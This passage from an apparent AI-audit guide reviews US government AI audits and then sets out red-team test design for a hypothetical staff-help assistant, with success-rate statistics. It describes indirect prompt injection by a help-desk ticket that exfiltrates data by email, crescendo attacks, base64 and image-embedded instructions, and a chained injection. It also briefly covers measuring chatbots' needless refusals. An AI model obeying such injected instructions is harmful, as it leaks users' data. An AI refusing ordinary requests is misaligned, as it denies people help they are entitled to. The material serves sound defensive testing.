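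GAO found at least one defect in 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether the AI was in operation.

Contracted tools were easy to miss. The inventory left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me used any. It also omitted several contracted tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. Officials responsible for missing entries knew that the IRS had rules on AI but didn't realise that the rules covered contracted tools.

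The auditors of the staff-help assistant can guard against this by making a second list from sources that don't depend on anyone's memory, such as contracts, invoices from AI providers and the applications connected to the company's sign-in system, and comparing it with the official inventory. But IRS procurement officials pointed out that a contract may describe the desired result without mentioning AI. An official who had piloted a keyword search still thought it feasible.

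An inventory entry should also let the auditors find the system's owner. In 2025 the IRS lost many staff at short notice, and officials told GAO that those who remained could struggle to tell which AI projects were active, paused or cancelled. The AI governance team lost over three-quarters of its people, including contractors, and suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries. The owner named in an entry may therefore have left months ago. The auditors should ask the named person to confirm that they still hold the role.

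It is harder to decide how much a single entry should cover. One IRS entry described a model that selected tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since begun using it to select returns for enforcement. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and carries its own risks. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had similar goals. GAO's approach is safer for generative AI. The same chat tool can draft a meeting agenda in one office and a patient's notes in another, and a single entry would give both uses the same risk rating.

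### Authorisation

An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision to let a system run and to accept its residual risk. A 2014 USDA regulation requires one for every IT system, including contractors' systems and cloud services. But 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without one, and USDA had not entered those 73 in its security tracking system. Two of the other nine lacked required documents.

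For 73 uses, management had no formal assurance that security controls were in place. USDA OIG did not attack any of these systems, so the figure doesn't show how many were insecure. The inspectors attribute the missing assurance to a process that put AI adoption ahead of cybersecurity and governance. The age of the regulation supports their explanation, since the department didn't need new AI guidance to know that the rule applied.

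The inspectors also chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact and asked for their assessments. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented them as required. Because the inspectors picked the eight by judgement, the result can't be extended to the other 74. Officials said they had not updated or developed any policies to cover AI, which left USDA without the generative AI policy OMB required.

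USDA agreed with all four recommendations and set completion dates between June and December 2026. Its main remedy for the inventory is a checklist for IT purchases that includes a question about whether AI is involved. This should catch new purchases, but it could miss a free website or an AI feature that a vendor adds to a product USDA already owns. USDA also plans to have a process by the end of December for checking already authorised systems for newly introduced AI, which would close part of that gap.

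The staff-help assistant could have a genuine approval that does not cover everything it does. Suppose the chief information officer signed an approval for a tool that searches documents, and the team connected the email tool a month later. Nobody has authorised the assistant to send email. The auditors find this by comparing the approval with the system map, component by component.

### Risk classification at Veterans Affairs

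In its patient-safety review, VA OIG traced one classification decision from the official label to what staff were doing. The inspectors did not try to break into the chat tools or measure how often the tools made mistakes.

The review began on 14 October 2025 and stopped from 20 October to 12 November because of a government shutdown. The inspectors held their last interview on 2 February 2026 and finished their analysis three days later. They read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders from the department's health service and IT office. They also used Copilot Chat, one of the tools under review, to go through transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals.

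VA allowed staff to use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it had built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It could not measure how widely clinicians used them, so the inspectors looked for indirect evidence. A discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which is evidence of interest but not of clinical use. The inspectors found better evidence in an application for sharing prompts, where they classed 79 of the 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. The department could have found these 79 prompts itself, since they were on its own internal site. People chose which prompts to share, so the proportion of clinical prompts may be quite different in everyday use.

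VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note. The department classified the scribe as high-impact and applied OMB's minimum practices to it. VA did not classify either chat tool as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts were for similar work.

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the individual user's responsibility. VA OIG considers the comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool composes new text, such as a record entry based on a visit transcript. A clinician who pastes that entry into the patient's record may add an invented detail to it.

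A better argument for VA's decision is that the chatbots' output is not a principal basis for decisions, which is M-25-21's test for high-impact AI. A VA official said in January that clinicians use AI only as support and that staff make every decision about care, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. VA OIG likewise did not count its own use of Copilot Chat as high-impact because the tool was not the principal basis for its decisions. But this argument doesn't explain why VA classified the scribe as high-impact and not the chatbots, since the scribe also only drafts a note.

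VA's 2025 inventory does not explain the difference either. It lists 367 AI uses, 215 of them high-impact. It also has a category for uses that VA had presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not, but according to Nextgov, VA placed none there.

Pressure to cut barriers influenced the decision. Leaders told the inspectors that they had put quick access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." M-25-21 partly supports that view, since it directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but it also requires risk management in proportion to the expected risk. Light rules may be reasonable for drafting a meeting agenda with VA GPT, but they are much harder to defend for a medical note.

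Other auditors can copy the inspectors' method of comparing a system's risk classification with its actual use. For the staff-help assistant, they might read 200 logged questions with the names removed. If the company classified the assistant as a low-risk source of general information and 40 of the questions concern sickness or disputed pay, the classification needs review.

### Tracing output and reporting errors

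VA had no way to identify notes that staff had produced with AI. An investigator who finds a wrong dose in a patient's record will want to know whether a chat tool wrote the entry. The department also could not trace the affected notes after discovering a fault in a widely shared prompt.

The reporting system for safety events had the same gap. It receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and VA OIG searched it and found no mention of AI. This is not evidence that the tools caused no harm, because the form had no AI category and a patient safety manager might file an event by its outcome without recording that a chat tool played a part.

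The department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 for an AI option on the form, but the request had not led to a formal decision. AI leaders had not coordinated with the centre when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. The centre's AI lead reported meeting with the health service's digital office only once on the subject.

VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or their output, so VA OIG took its error figures from an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation. That study found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact, and 44% of them were rated major. It also found that 3.5% of relevant sentences were missing from the output, and 17% of these omissions were rated major. The rates could differ at VA, where staff use other prompts and perhaps other models.

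Both checks are quick on the staff-help assistant. The auditors pick ten emails it sent last month and try to recover the prompt, retrieved documents and model version for each, and to identify the employee behind it. Then they report a harmless error through the route employees would use, and see who receives the report and whether that person knows what to do.

### What changed at Veterans Affairs

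Before their final report, the inspectors published an interim memo, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 January 2026. They warned that the health service had no formal process to report, track and respond to safety problems with generative AI.

VA's AI leaders then gave the patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The centre planned to work with the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add an AI category to it in a forthcoming update. It also planned to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events. At the time of the final report, most of the practical changes were still to come.

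The final report made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

1. Review the current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks, and plan the implementation.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chat tools.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient-safety programmes, and make sure that staff can identify and report AI-related events.

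The Under Secretary agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. For the first two, he promised guidance from a working group on clinical use, including performance checks before deployment, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. For the third, he reported that the patient safety centre had already supplied material for future releases of AI tools and was leading the changes to the reporting system. The target date for all three is April 2027, and VA OIG listed them as open when it published the report.

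The replies set no interim limit on clinical use, so staff may use the chat tools for another ten months before the guidance is due. They also mention "transparency mechanisms" without committing the department to marking AI-written notes. An auditor who returns in 2027 should therefore test whether anyone can trace a note, rather than accept new guidance as proof that they can.

### Tools that nobody approved

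Shadow AI is the use of AI tools without the IT department's approval. It can't be in the inventory, so the auditors have to look for it elsewhere.

In June 2023, the Treasury told its staff not to send ChatGPT or other public language models queries that might reveal sensitive or non-public information. The IRS responded by blocking AI websites, 39 of them by the time of TIGTA's evaluation. TIGTA used web traffic logs, which recorded 531 attempts to reach ChatGPT between 31 October 2023 and 29 January 2024. Blocking worked for sites that had a rule, but the security team had never written one for another AI site it had identified as off limits, and the logs showed 191 successful visits to that site. One employee also reached a generative AI site through a separate platform meant for training and web conferences.

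The IRS closed both routes after TIGTA pointed them out, and agreed to review its traffic logs regularly. A public register of inspector general reports lists TIGTA's recommendation on this as open, but gives no date for that status.

These figures count visits rather than people, so a handful of employees could account for most of the 191. The logs TIGTA describes do not record what anyone typed, so the visits prove only that employees had an opportunity to leak taxpayer data. The logs also exclude traffic on personal phones.

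Blocking a useful tool may also lead staff to use one that is harder to detect. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI and directed them to limit access to specific services based on risk assessments. VA took a more open approach and gave its staff approved tools. Staff therefore have less reason to paste patient data into a public website, but the 79 clinical prompts show that they can still use an approved tool for work that nobody has assessed.

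For the company with the staff-help assistant, the auditors start with the network logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. They then interview employees from several departments, after management has promised in writing not to punish anyone for their answers. It helps to ask which tasks people take to other tools and what the approved assistant does badly. If the payroll team uses a public chatbot because the assistant can't read spreadsheets, the team will still need help with spreadsheets after the chatbot is blocked.

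## Designing and running the technical tests

A test objective defines what the assistant must not do. A test case adds enough detail that a second tester could repeat the attempt. It specifies the starting state, the attacker's input and the channel used to send it, the harmful result, the evidence to record and where to find it, and the cleanup.

### One complete test case

In the second of the staff-help assistant's five objectives, for example, an outsider's ticket makes the assistant send internal information to an address outside the company. The tester runs this case on the isolated copy, which starts with a test account for an invented HR officer and an invented file that this officer has permission to open. The file contains a code word that appears nowhere else.

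Before any attack, the tester has the HR officer use the assistant to summarise a harmless ticket and send an ordinary email. If the email tool doesn't work on the copy, every attack will fail and the company will wrongly conclude that the assistant resisted them.

The tester sends the attack through the help desk's mailbox, because an outsider has no other way in. The email comes from an outside address on the dummy mail server and instructs the assistant to find the code word and email it to that address. The message becomes a ticket, and the HR officer then asks the assistant to summarise it. Pasting the same text into the chat would be quicker but would bypass the ticket reader and any filter on incoming mail. For document search, OWASP similarly recommends putting the attack in a document, letting the real indexing process take it in, and checking that a search returns it before testing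 whether the model follows the attack's instructions.

The harmful result occurs when the code word arrives in the outside mailbox. The tester doesn't rely on the assistant's output, which can be wrong about whether an email was sent. OWASP likewise considers checks on downstream effects generally more effective than scans of the model's output. If the code word doesn't arrive, the tester finds out how far the attack got.

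| How far the attack got | Where the tester sees it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction never entered the model's input | Logged input | The ticket reader or a mail filter |
| The model read the instruction but called no tool | Logged output | The model, on this occasion |
| The model called the email tool, but no email left | Tool log | A check in the application's code |
| The email waited for approval and went no further | Approval queue | A person |
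| The code word arrived | Outside mailbox | Nothing |

The second row describes the weakest protection, because a differently worded ticket might succeed. A check in the code is much stronger, because the application can apply the same rule to the recipient's address however the ticket is worded.

As evidence, the tester saves the ticket, the model's full input, the retrieved passages, every tool call, the mail server's log and any alert, along with the time and each component's version. A screenshot of the chat is not enough, because the HR officer may see a good summary while the email goes out in the background.

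To clean up, the tester deletes the ticket and the emails, clears the conversation history and restores the document index from a saved copy. The next trial uses a new code word so that a leftover from the first can't be mistaken for a second leak. Further trials are necessary because the same ticket may fail in one trial and succeed in the next.

### Ordinary web and cloud testing

In the first round of testing, which needs no prompts, testers check the chat page's sign-in and sessions, the cloud storage settings, the stored passwords and keys, the age of each software component and the permissions of the ticket tool's database account. OWASP adds the programs that open PDF and Office files for the index, since a malicious file can exploit them before any model reads it. Testers also check whether the assistant can alter or suppress its own logs.

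This round comes first because an intruder who can read the document index directly does not need to trick the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that discussions of generative AI security often overlook such existing weaknesses. They cite researchers who used the lengths of the tokens sent to the user to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The flaw was in how the data was transmitted, not in the model, and only a safer transmission method could fix it.

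Conventional testing misses attacks in which every component works as designed. When the attack in the outsider's ticket succeeds, the HR officer's account is valid and the email tool has permission to send, so a vulnerability scanner finds nothing wrong.

### Manual probing

Next, a tester spends a day or two talking to the assistant, reading its refusals and trying different wordings. Microsoft's experience supports starting with manual testing. Its AI red team was formed in 2018, and Bullwinkel and colleagues base their lessons on the more than 80 operations it had carried out by October 2024, which covered over 100 products. Some products were models offered through a cloud service, and others were systems built around models, such as copilots and plugins. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. Since then it has devoted more of its operations to harmful content, though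 it still tests for data theft, leaked credentials and ways to run an attacker's code.

The team found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal parameters to calculate an input that will produce the attacker's chosen output. It needs a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. One basic technique, writing malicious instructions on an image, got past the safeguards of a vision model that usually refused the same kind of request in text.

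Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend matching the attack to what the model can do. Larger models can often read base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and may follow malicious instructions written in it. A smaller model may not understand the encoding, so testing it with a hundred encoded attacks could waste time. The tester can check whether the staff-help assistant understands base64 by sending it one harmless encoded sentence.

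The review presents practitioners' lessons and five case studies, but no overall success rates. It is good evidence that simple attacks are worth trying early, but deployers can't use it to predict how often those attacks will work on another system.

Manual probing can find weaknesses nobody had thought of, but it covers few cases and gives little evidence of how often a weakness occurs. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Few teams have time to do that for every question in a first audit.

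### Automated runs

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, automates much of the repetitive work in these tests. A tester gives it an objective and some starting prompts. Components called converters rewrite each prompt, for example by encoding it, and PyRIT sends the results to the target. A scorer then checks whether each reply meets the objective. In more elaborate strategies, an attacking model uses the reply to generate the next prompt, and this repeats until an attack succeeds or the run reaches its limit.

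NVIDIA's garak, also open source, is closer to a conventional vulnerability scanner. The tester points it at a model or an application's interface and chooses from ready-made sets of attacks, called probes. Programs called detectors check the replies, and garak reports how often each probe succeeded. Garak is usually quicker to get started with, while PyRIT suits attacks that the tester has to design for one system. Both projects change often, and Microsoft's published description of PyRIT dates from January 2025, so testers should read the current release notes, use one version throughout the audit and save the configuration with the results.

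By default, neither tool is set up to treat an email as the staff-help assistant's dangerous output. If it reads only the chat reply, it will record a harmless summary and miss the leak. The tester has to write a small connector that creates the ticket, uses the HR officer's account to request a summary, and searches the outside mailbox for the code word. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with its own means of detection in this way. It also advises sending attacks through the application's interface instead of straight to the model, so that the test includes the production filters.

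The code word is easy to score because a text search can find it. Other results need a grader, meaning a person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, models do well at simple grading tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields, including medicine and cybersecurity. The team has asked subject experts to assess content that neither it nor a model could judge.

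Testers reword and encode an attack to check whether the filters recognise it in another form. OWASP gives the results limited weight when estimating risk. If an attack works only after many variations, a bored employee probably won't find it by chance, but someone trying to get salary data can use the same free tools as the tester.

A large automated run can also look more thorough than it is. If the provider's filter blocks 5,000 attacks for the same reason, those attacks have tested only one control.

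### Long conversations and the whole chain

An assistant that refuses a request in the first message may grant it in the tenth. Resistance to single messages doesn't predict resistance to longer conversations, so OWASP wants testers to run the two separately. In a crescendo attack, the tester begins with harmless questions and moves towards the objective in small steps, each of which sounds reasonable after the one before. For example, an employee might ask how the pay bands work, then which documents describe them, then what the top band's document says about the directors.

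Testers also stress-test the assistant by filling its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and by making a tool fail halfway through a task. If the application drops old messages to make room, they check that the system prompt remains. These conversations are slow to run and hard to repeat exactly, because each reply affects what the tester says next.

Tests of the whole chain come last. In one operation, Microsoft's red team first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then planted an indirect injection that made the model write a script to call those functions. When the script ran, it sent out private user data. Testers who examined the chat and the functions separately would probably have rated each weakness as minor.

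For the staff-help assistant, chain tests should include documents unlikely to rank first in a search. OWASP warns that some search systems retrieve unexpected passages, so a planted page may reach the model even if it looks barely relevant. The tester edits an ordinary IT guide from the contractor's account, waits for the index to update, and asks the kinds of questions employees ask. If the ticket tool then changes a record, the earlier rounds help to explain why, so the tester doesn't have to search the whole path from the guide to the database for the fault.

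### What the Singapore pilot tested

Microsoft's team tests its own company's products, so the Global AI Assurance Pilot is a better guide to what an ordinary deployer can do with outside help. The pilot began in Singapore in February 2025. Its 17 applications had to be live or intended for live use, and each deployer had to work with a tester from another organisation.

The deployers chose which risks to test in two ways, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Some rated each risk on a comprehensive list of AI risks for their application. Others began with what would most harm their organisation and the people affected. The second way was often quicker, but a deployer may have to justify the choices later, especially in a regulated industry. Inaccuracy was a concern in 15 applications, while security and inappropriate disclosure of data were concerns in only three each.

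Thirteen participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Five had problems with access to the application's interface or with its speed, and five ran into confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions. In four cases the testers couldn't trace in enough detail what happened inside the application. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A company that also wants testers to attack its tools would probably need to spend more, because the pilot mainly tested the applications' written output.

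Two firms tested Changi Airport's public chatbot. PRISM Eval used an automated tool to make thousands of adversarial attempts across six areas of harmful content. Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent different types of traveller, then used people and models to write large numbers of unusual but good-faith questions. Guardrails AI looked for made-up answers, toxic content and needless refusals. It measured needless refusals as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, given its purpose and the information it had retrieved. This measure would reveal a chatbot that does very well on safety by refusing almost everything.

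Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how doctors should follow up each patient. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with answers set by a human expert. It then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts. The other used the fixed decision tree in the medical guideline to check whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts. If the final advice is wrong, the hospital can tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Ordinary scripts perform both checks, so no second model is needed to judge the results.

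The main report gives no failure rates for either application, because the foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), did not ask to see any test results. The pilot therefore shows how outside testers can examine a live application, but not how well these applications performed.

Checks inside the application also help testers improve their attacks. Advai, which tested a fact-checking service called Checkmate, refined its attacks once it knew how the output of each step fed into the next. The auditors of the staff-help assistant can do the same if the company lets them read the retrieved passages and tool calls.

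IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turns this experience into voluntary guidelines. It covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The deployer selects the relevant risks, sets a pass mark for each, runs the tests and then decides whether the application has passed. There is no universal pass mark, because a medical application needs more accurate answers than one for general enquiries. Setting the pass marks before the tests makes it harder for a team to declare a disappointing score good enough.

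The kit recommends testing the complete application's output first and then its components, particularly when the output falls short. For data leaks, testers record what kind of data comes out, how often and how easily. They also check that the application still gives useful answers. IMDA lists no public benchmark for leaks, because the data at risk differs from one application to the next. For indirect prompt injection, it lists Microsoft's BIPIA benchmark but warns that testers may have to adapt such benchmarks to their own application.

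The kit is mainly for testing text-producing applications before release, and IMDA counts agents among the newer systems that raise further concerns. The company with the staff-help assistant can use the kit's pass marks and component tests, but OWASP's advice on agents is more useful for the ticket and email tools.

### A first set for a short audit

A tester with only a few days must choose which tests to run. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, published on 26 November 2025, groups repeatable test cases into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. It covers trustworthiness in general, so it includes tests for bias and false statements as well as for attacks. OWASP calls it the first open, community-driven standard of its kind. The 32 test cases in the project files are too many for a short audit, and several concern the training of a model that the deployer only rents.

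The table shows a possible selection for the staff-help assistant.

| Layer | Number of cases | Run first | Leave for later, or ask the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; sensitive data leak; unsafe outputs; limits on agent behaviour | Content bias; explainability; copying of the model through its answers |
| Model | 7 | None | Poisoned training data; whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data |
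| Infrastructure | 6 | Plugin boundary violations; capability misuse | Theft of the model during development; poisoned fine-tuning |
| Data | 5 | Data theft while the system runs | Diversity of datasets; exposure of training data |

These eight cases cover the ways the first four objectives could fail, and the tester checks for alerts and usable logs in every one. Another system would need a different selection. The first set should include tests for toxic output and false statements for a public chatbot, and the test for bias for a recruitment tool.

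If the company can pay for only three days, the tester might spend the first on the database account, stored passwords and other conventional weaknesses, the second on checking document permissions by searching from different employees' accounts, and the third on the ticket designed to trigger an email. This plan omits most automated attacks on the chat box, which are the easiest tests to buy but probably the least informative for this assistant.

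OWASP recommends a testing team that understands both AI and attack techniques, with expertise in search systems if the application retrieves documents. Many document search failures come from faulty permissions or careless file handling, and a tester who only writes prompts won't find them.

### Dividing the work between people and models

Models can now suggest attacks, judge the results and write the findings, so a deployer has to decide how much of this work to give them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 university students attack a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Most had no red-teaming experience. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half started with the agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the finished conversation, and the third drafted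 a report.

With the agents' help, the students' average attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced a failure) rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Overall, 51 of 310 attempts succeeded with help, compared with 11 of 248 without. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. The average student also tried 3.3 kinds of attack with help, up from 2.5 without. But the agents didn't add any new kinds, because the group as a whole had already tried them all without help.

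Suggestions were most useful to students who didn't know where to begin. Six students said the suggestions had also narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that they had started writing prompts in the same style. Students may also have learned something. Attacks they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session and 4.4% in the session without help, though the study wasn't designed to isolate the cause.

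The success rates may be unreliable because the students decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, and in the assisted session they could see the flagging agent's assessment. That agent flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, over five times as many as the students counted as successes, but the students chose the same failure category as the agent for 264 of the 275. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. No independent expert judged the conversations, so some of the improvement could come from more generous marking. The students mainly tried single messages and had no email tool or database to attack.

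The agents' suggestions seem to have been more valuable than their verdicts. For the staff-help assistant, a person should write the first attacks before seeing any suggestions, then have a model generate variations. People should also read a sample of the transcripts and record their own verdicts before they see the model's. The tester who watched the code word arrive in the mailbox should write up that finding, even if a model would write a longer version. In the study, the median report was 52 words with help and 16 without, but much of the extra text came directly from the drafting agent.

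Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The interviewees wanted to know which attacks had failed as well as which had succeeded, and to replay a successful attack after a fix. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project, supports such replays by turning known attacks on agents into tests that developers can rerun. The interviewees also wanted to check the auditing agents, including when the attack generator had last been updated. One described the new job as "to manage the red teaming agents." That job includes recording the version of every agent in the audit, because a drop in the assistant's failures next year could mean that the assistant is safer or that the agent looking for failures has changed.

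## Counting results: repeated trials and grader errors

The same ticket can fail in one trial and succeed in the next because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but a temperature of zero doesn't remove all of it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the outcome changed between runs for 5% to 12% of the requests at temperature zero and for 13% to 24% at the highest temperature. Part of this variation came from the model that classified the replies.

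If the attack in a ticket succeeds 4% of the time, a tester who tries it only once will probably see it fail and report that the assistant resisted it.

### The rate, its denominator and its interval

Testers therefore repeat each attack and report an attack success rate, the share of trials that reached the stated harmful result. This rate is hard to interpret unless the report says which attempts it counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. The competitors succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But they could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%.

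The results also depend on how success is defined. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if it did the damage and the agent's final reply hid it from the user. For the staff-help assistant, a leaked code word counts as a successful attack whether or not the HR officer notices.

Suppose the tester runs the outsider's ticket attack 300 times and the code word arrives 12 times, a rate of 4%. Another 300 trials would probably give a slightly different number, so the tester adds a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. The Wilson interval works well for small counts:

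(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.04), n is the number of trials (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. One success in 25 trials is also 4%, but its interval runs from 0.7% to 20%, which is too wide to be very useful.

### A low rate over many attempts

An outsider can send many tickets with almost no effort, and staff will keep asking the assistant to summarise them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 4%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. The two ends of the interval for p give 69% and 97%.

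The company then changes the assistant, and the tester runs another 300 trials without any successes. The true rate could still be nearly 1%, so it would be wrong to report 0%. At a rate of 1%, 300 trials in a row would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after zero successes in n trials is about 3/n, which is 1% here. At that rate, an outsider who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting through at least once.

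To bring the 39% below 5%, the tester would need about 2,900 trials without a success. Blocking outside addresses in the application's code and then testing that rule directly is usually less work.

### When attempts are not independent

The calculation for 50 attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose the tester wrote 30 different tickets and sent each one ten times, and the 12 successes came from just two tickets, six from each. The overall rate is still 4%. But if those two tickets work 60% of the time and the other 28 never work, an outsider who picks one of the 30 at random and sends it 50 times has only about a 7% chance of success. An outsider who sends all 30 once has an 84% chance, and one who already knows a good ticket has a 60% chance on the first try.

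The Wilson interval is also too narrow in this case, because the tester has sampled 30 tickets, not 300 unrelated attacks. The tester can get a better interval by thousands of times redrawing whole tickets at random, each with all ten of its trials, and recalculating the rate. The tester should at least list the successes for each ticket as well as the total. For larger audits, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate how difficult each test item is.

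*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attempts to hijack an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Differences between the tasks explain why it was lower.

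These differences can also change which attack looks most dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Their method models how success rates vary across harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

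Published rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported 89% for its own method, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. They also repeated 160 supposedly harmful requests up to 50 times each at a high temperature, without any special attack. They succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests, though some of the requests were fairly innocent.

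A fixed set of tickets also makes the assistant look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts after failed attempts. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote attacks specifically for the Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. Attackers can also practise on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones. The 39% for the changed assistant applies to an outsider who keeps sending the tester's tickets, so it is not a worst case.

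### When the grader is wrong

The false instructions in the assistant's third test objective can be worded in any way, unlike the code word, so a text search won't find them all. Suppose the tester uses a model as the grader, and it flags 24 of 300 answers (8%).

The true rate depends on two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

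true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this is 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. About 11 of the 300 attacks actually succeeded, and the grader caught nine or ten of them. It also wrongly flagged 5% of the 289 failures, adding 14 or 15 false alarms. More than half of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it grades nearly 95% of the answers correctly. This grader overstates the success rate when the true rate is below one in three and understates it when the true rate is higher.

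To measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of transcripts by hand without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include unflagged answers, because any successes the grader missed are among them. Real successes are rare, so a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about seven. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten successes and ten failures, then concentrating on whichever kind would narrow the interval more.

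*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). The study then used these rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs, assuming its error rates stayed the same throughout.

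The corrected rate needs its own interval, because the grader's error rates are also estimates. If the auditors had labelled 50 successes and 100 failures, Lee and colleagues' formula would put the true rate between 0% and about 9%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on five mistakes in 100 answers. Because only 24 answers were flagged, it is better for a person to read them all, remove the false alarms and then check a sample of the other 276 for missed successes.

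*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because the formula's denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is then small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points.

Some graders may be nearly that bad when they judge the results of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model graders with human labels and found that they did little better than chance. For one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. Combining several graders didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. But the human labellers saw only answers that another grader had flagged, which left out obvious refusals. The four graders would probably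 do better on an ordinary mix of answers.

A grader can also miss most of the successes. The grader in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of transaction agents in production, caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When such a grader finds no successes, the true rate is still largely unknown until people have checked a sample. The 3/n rule therefore holds only if the grader reliably detects successes.

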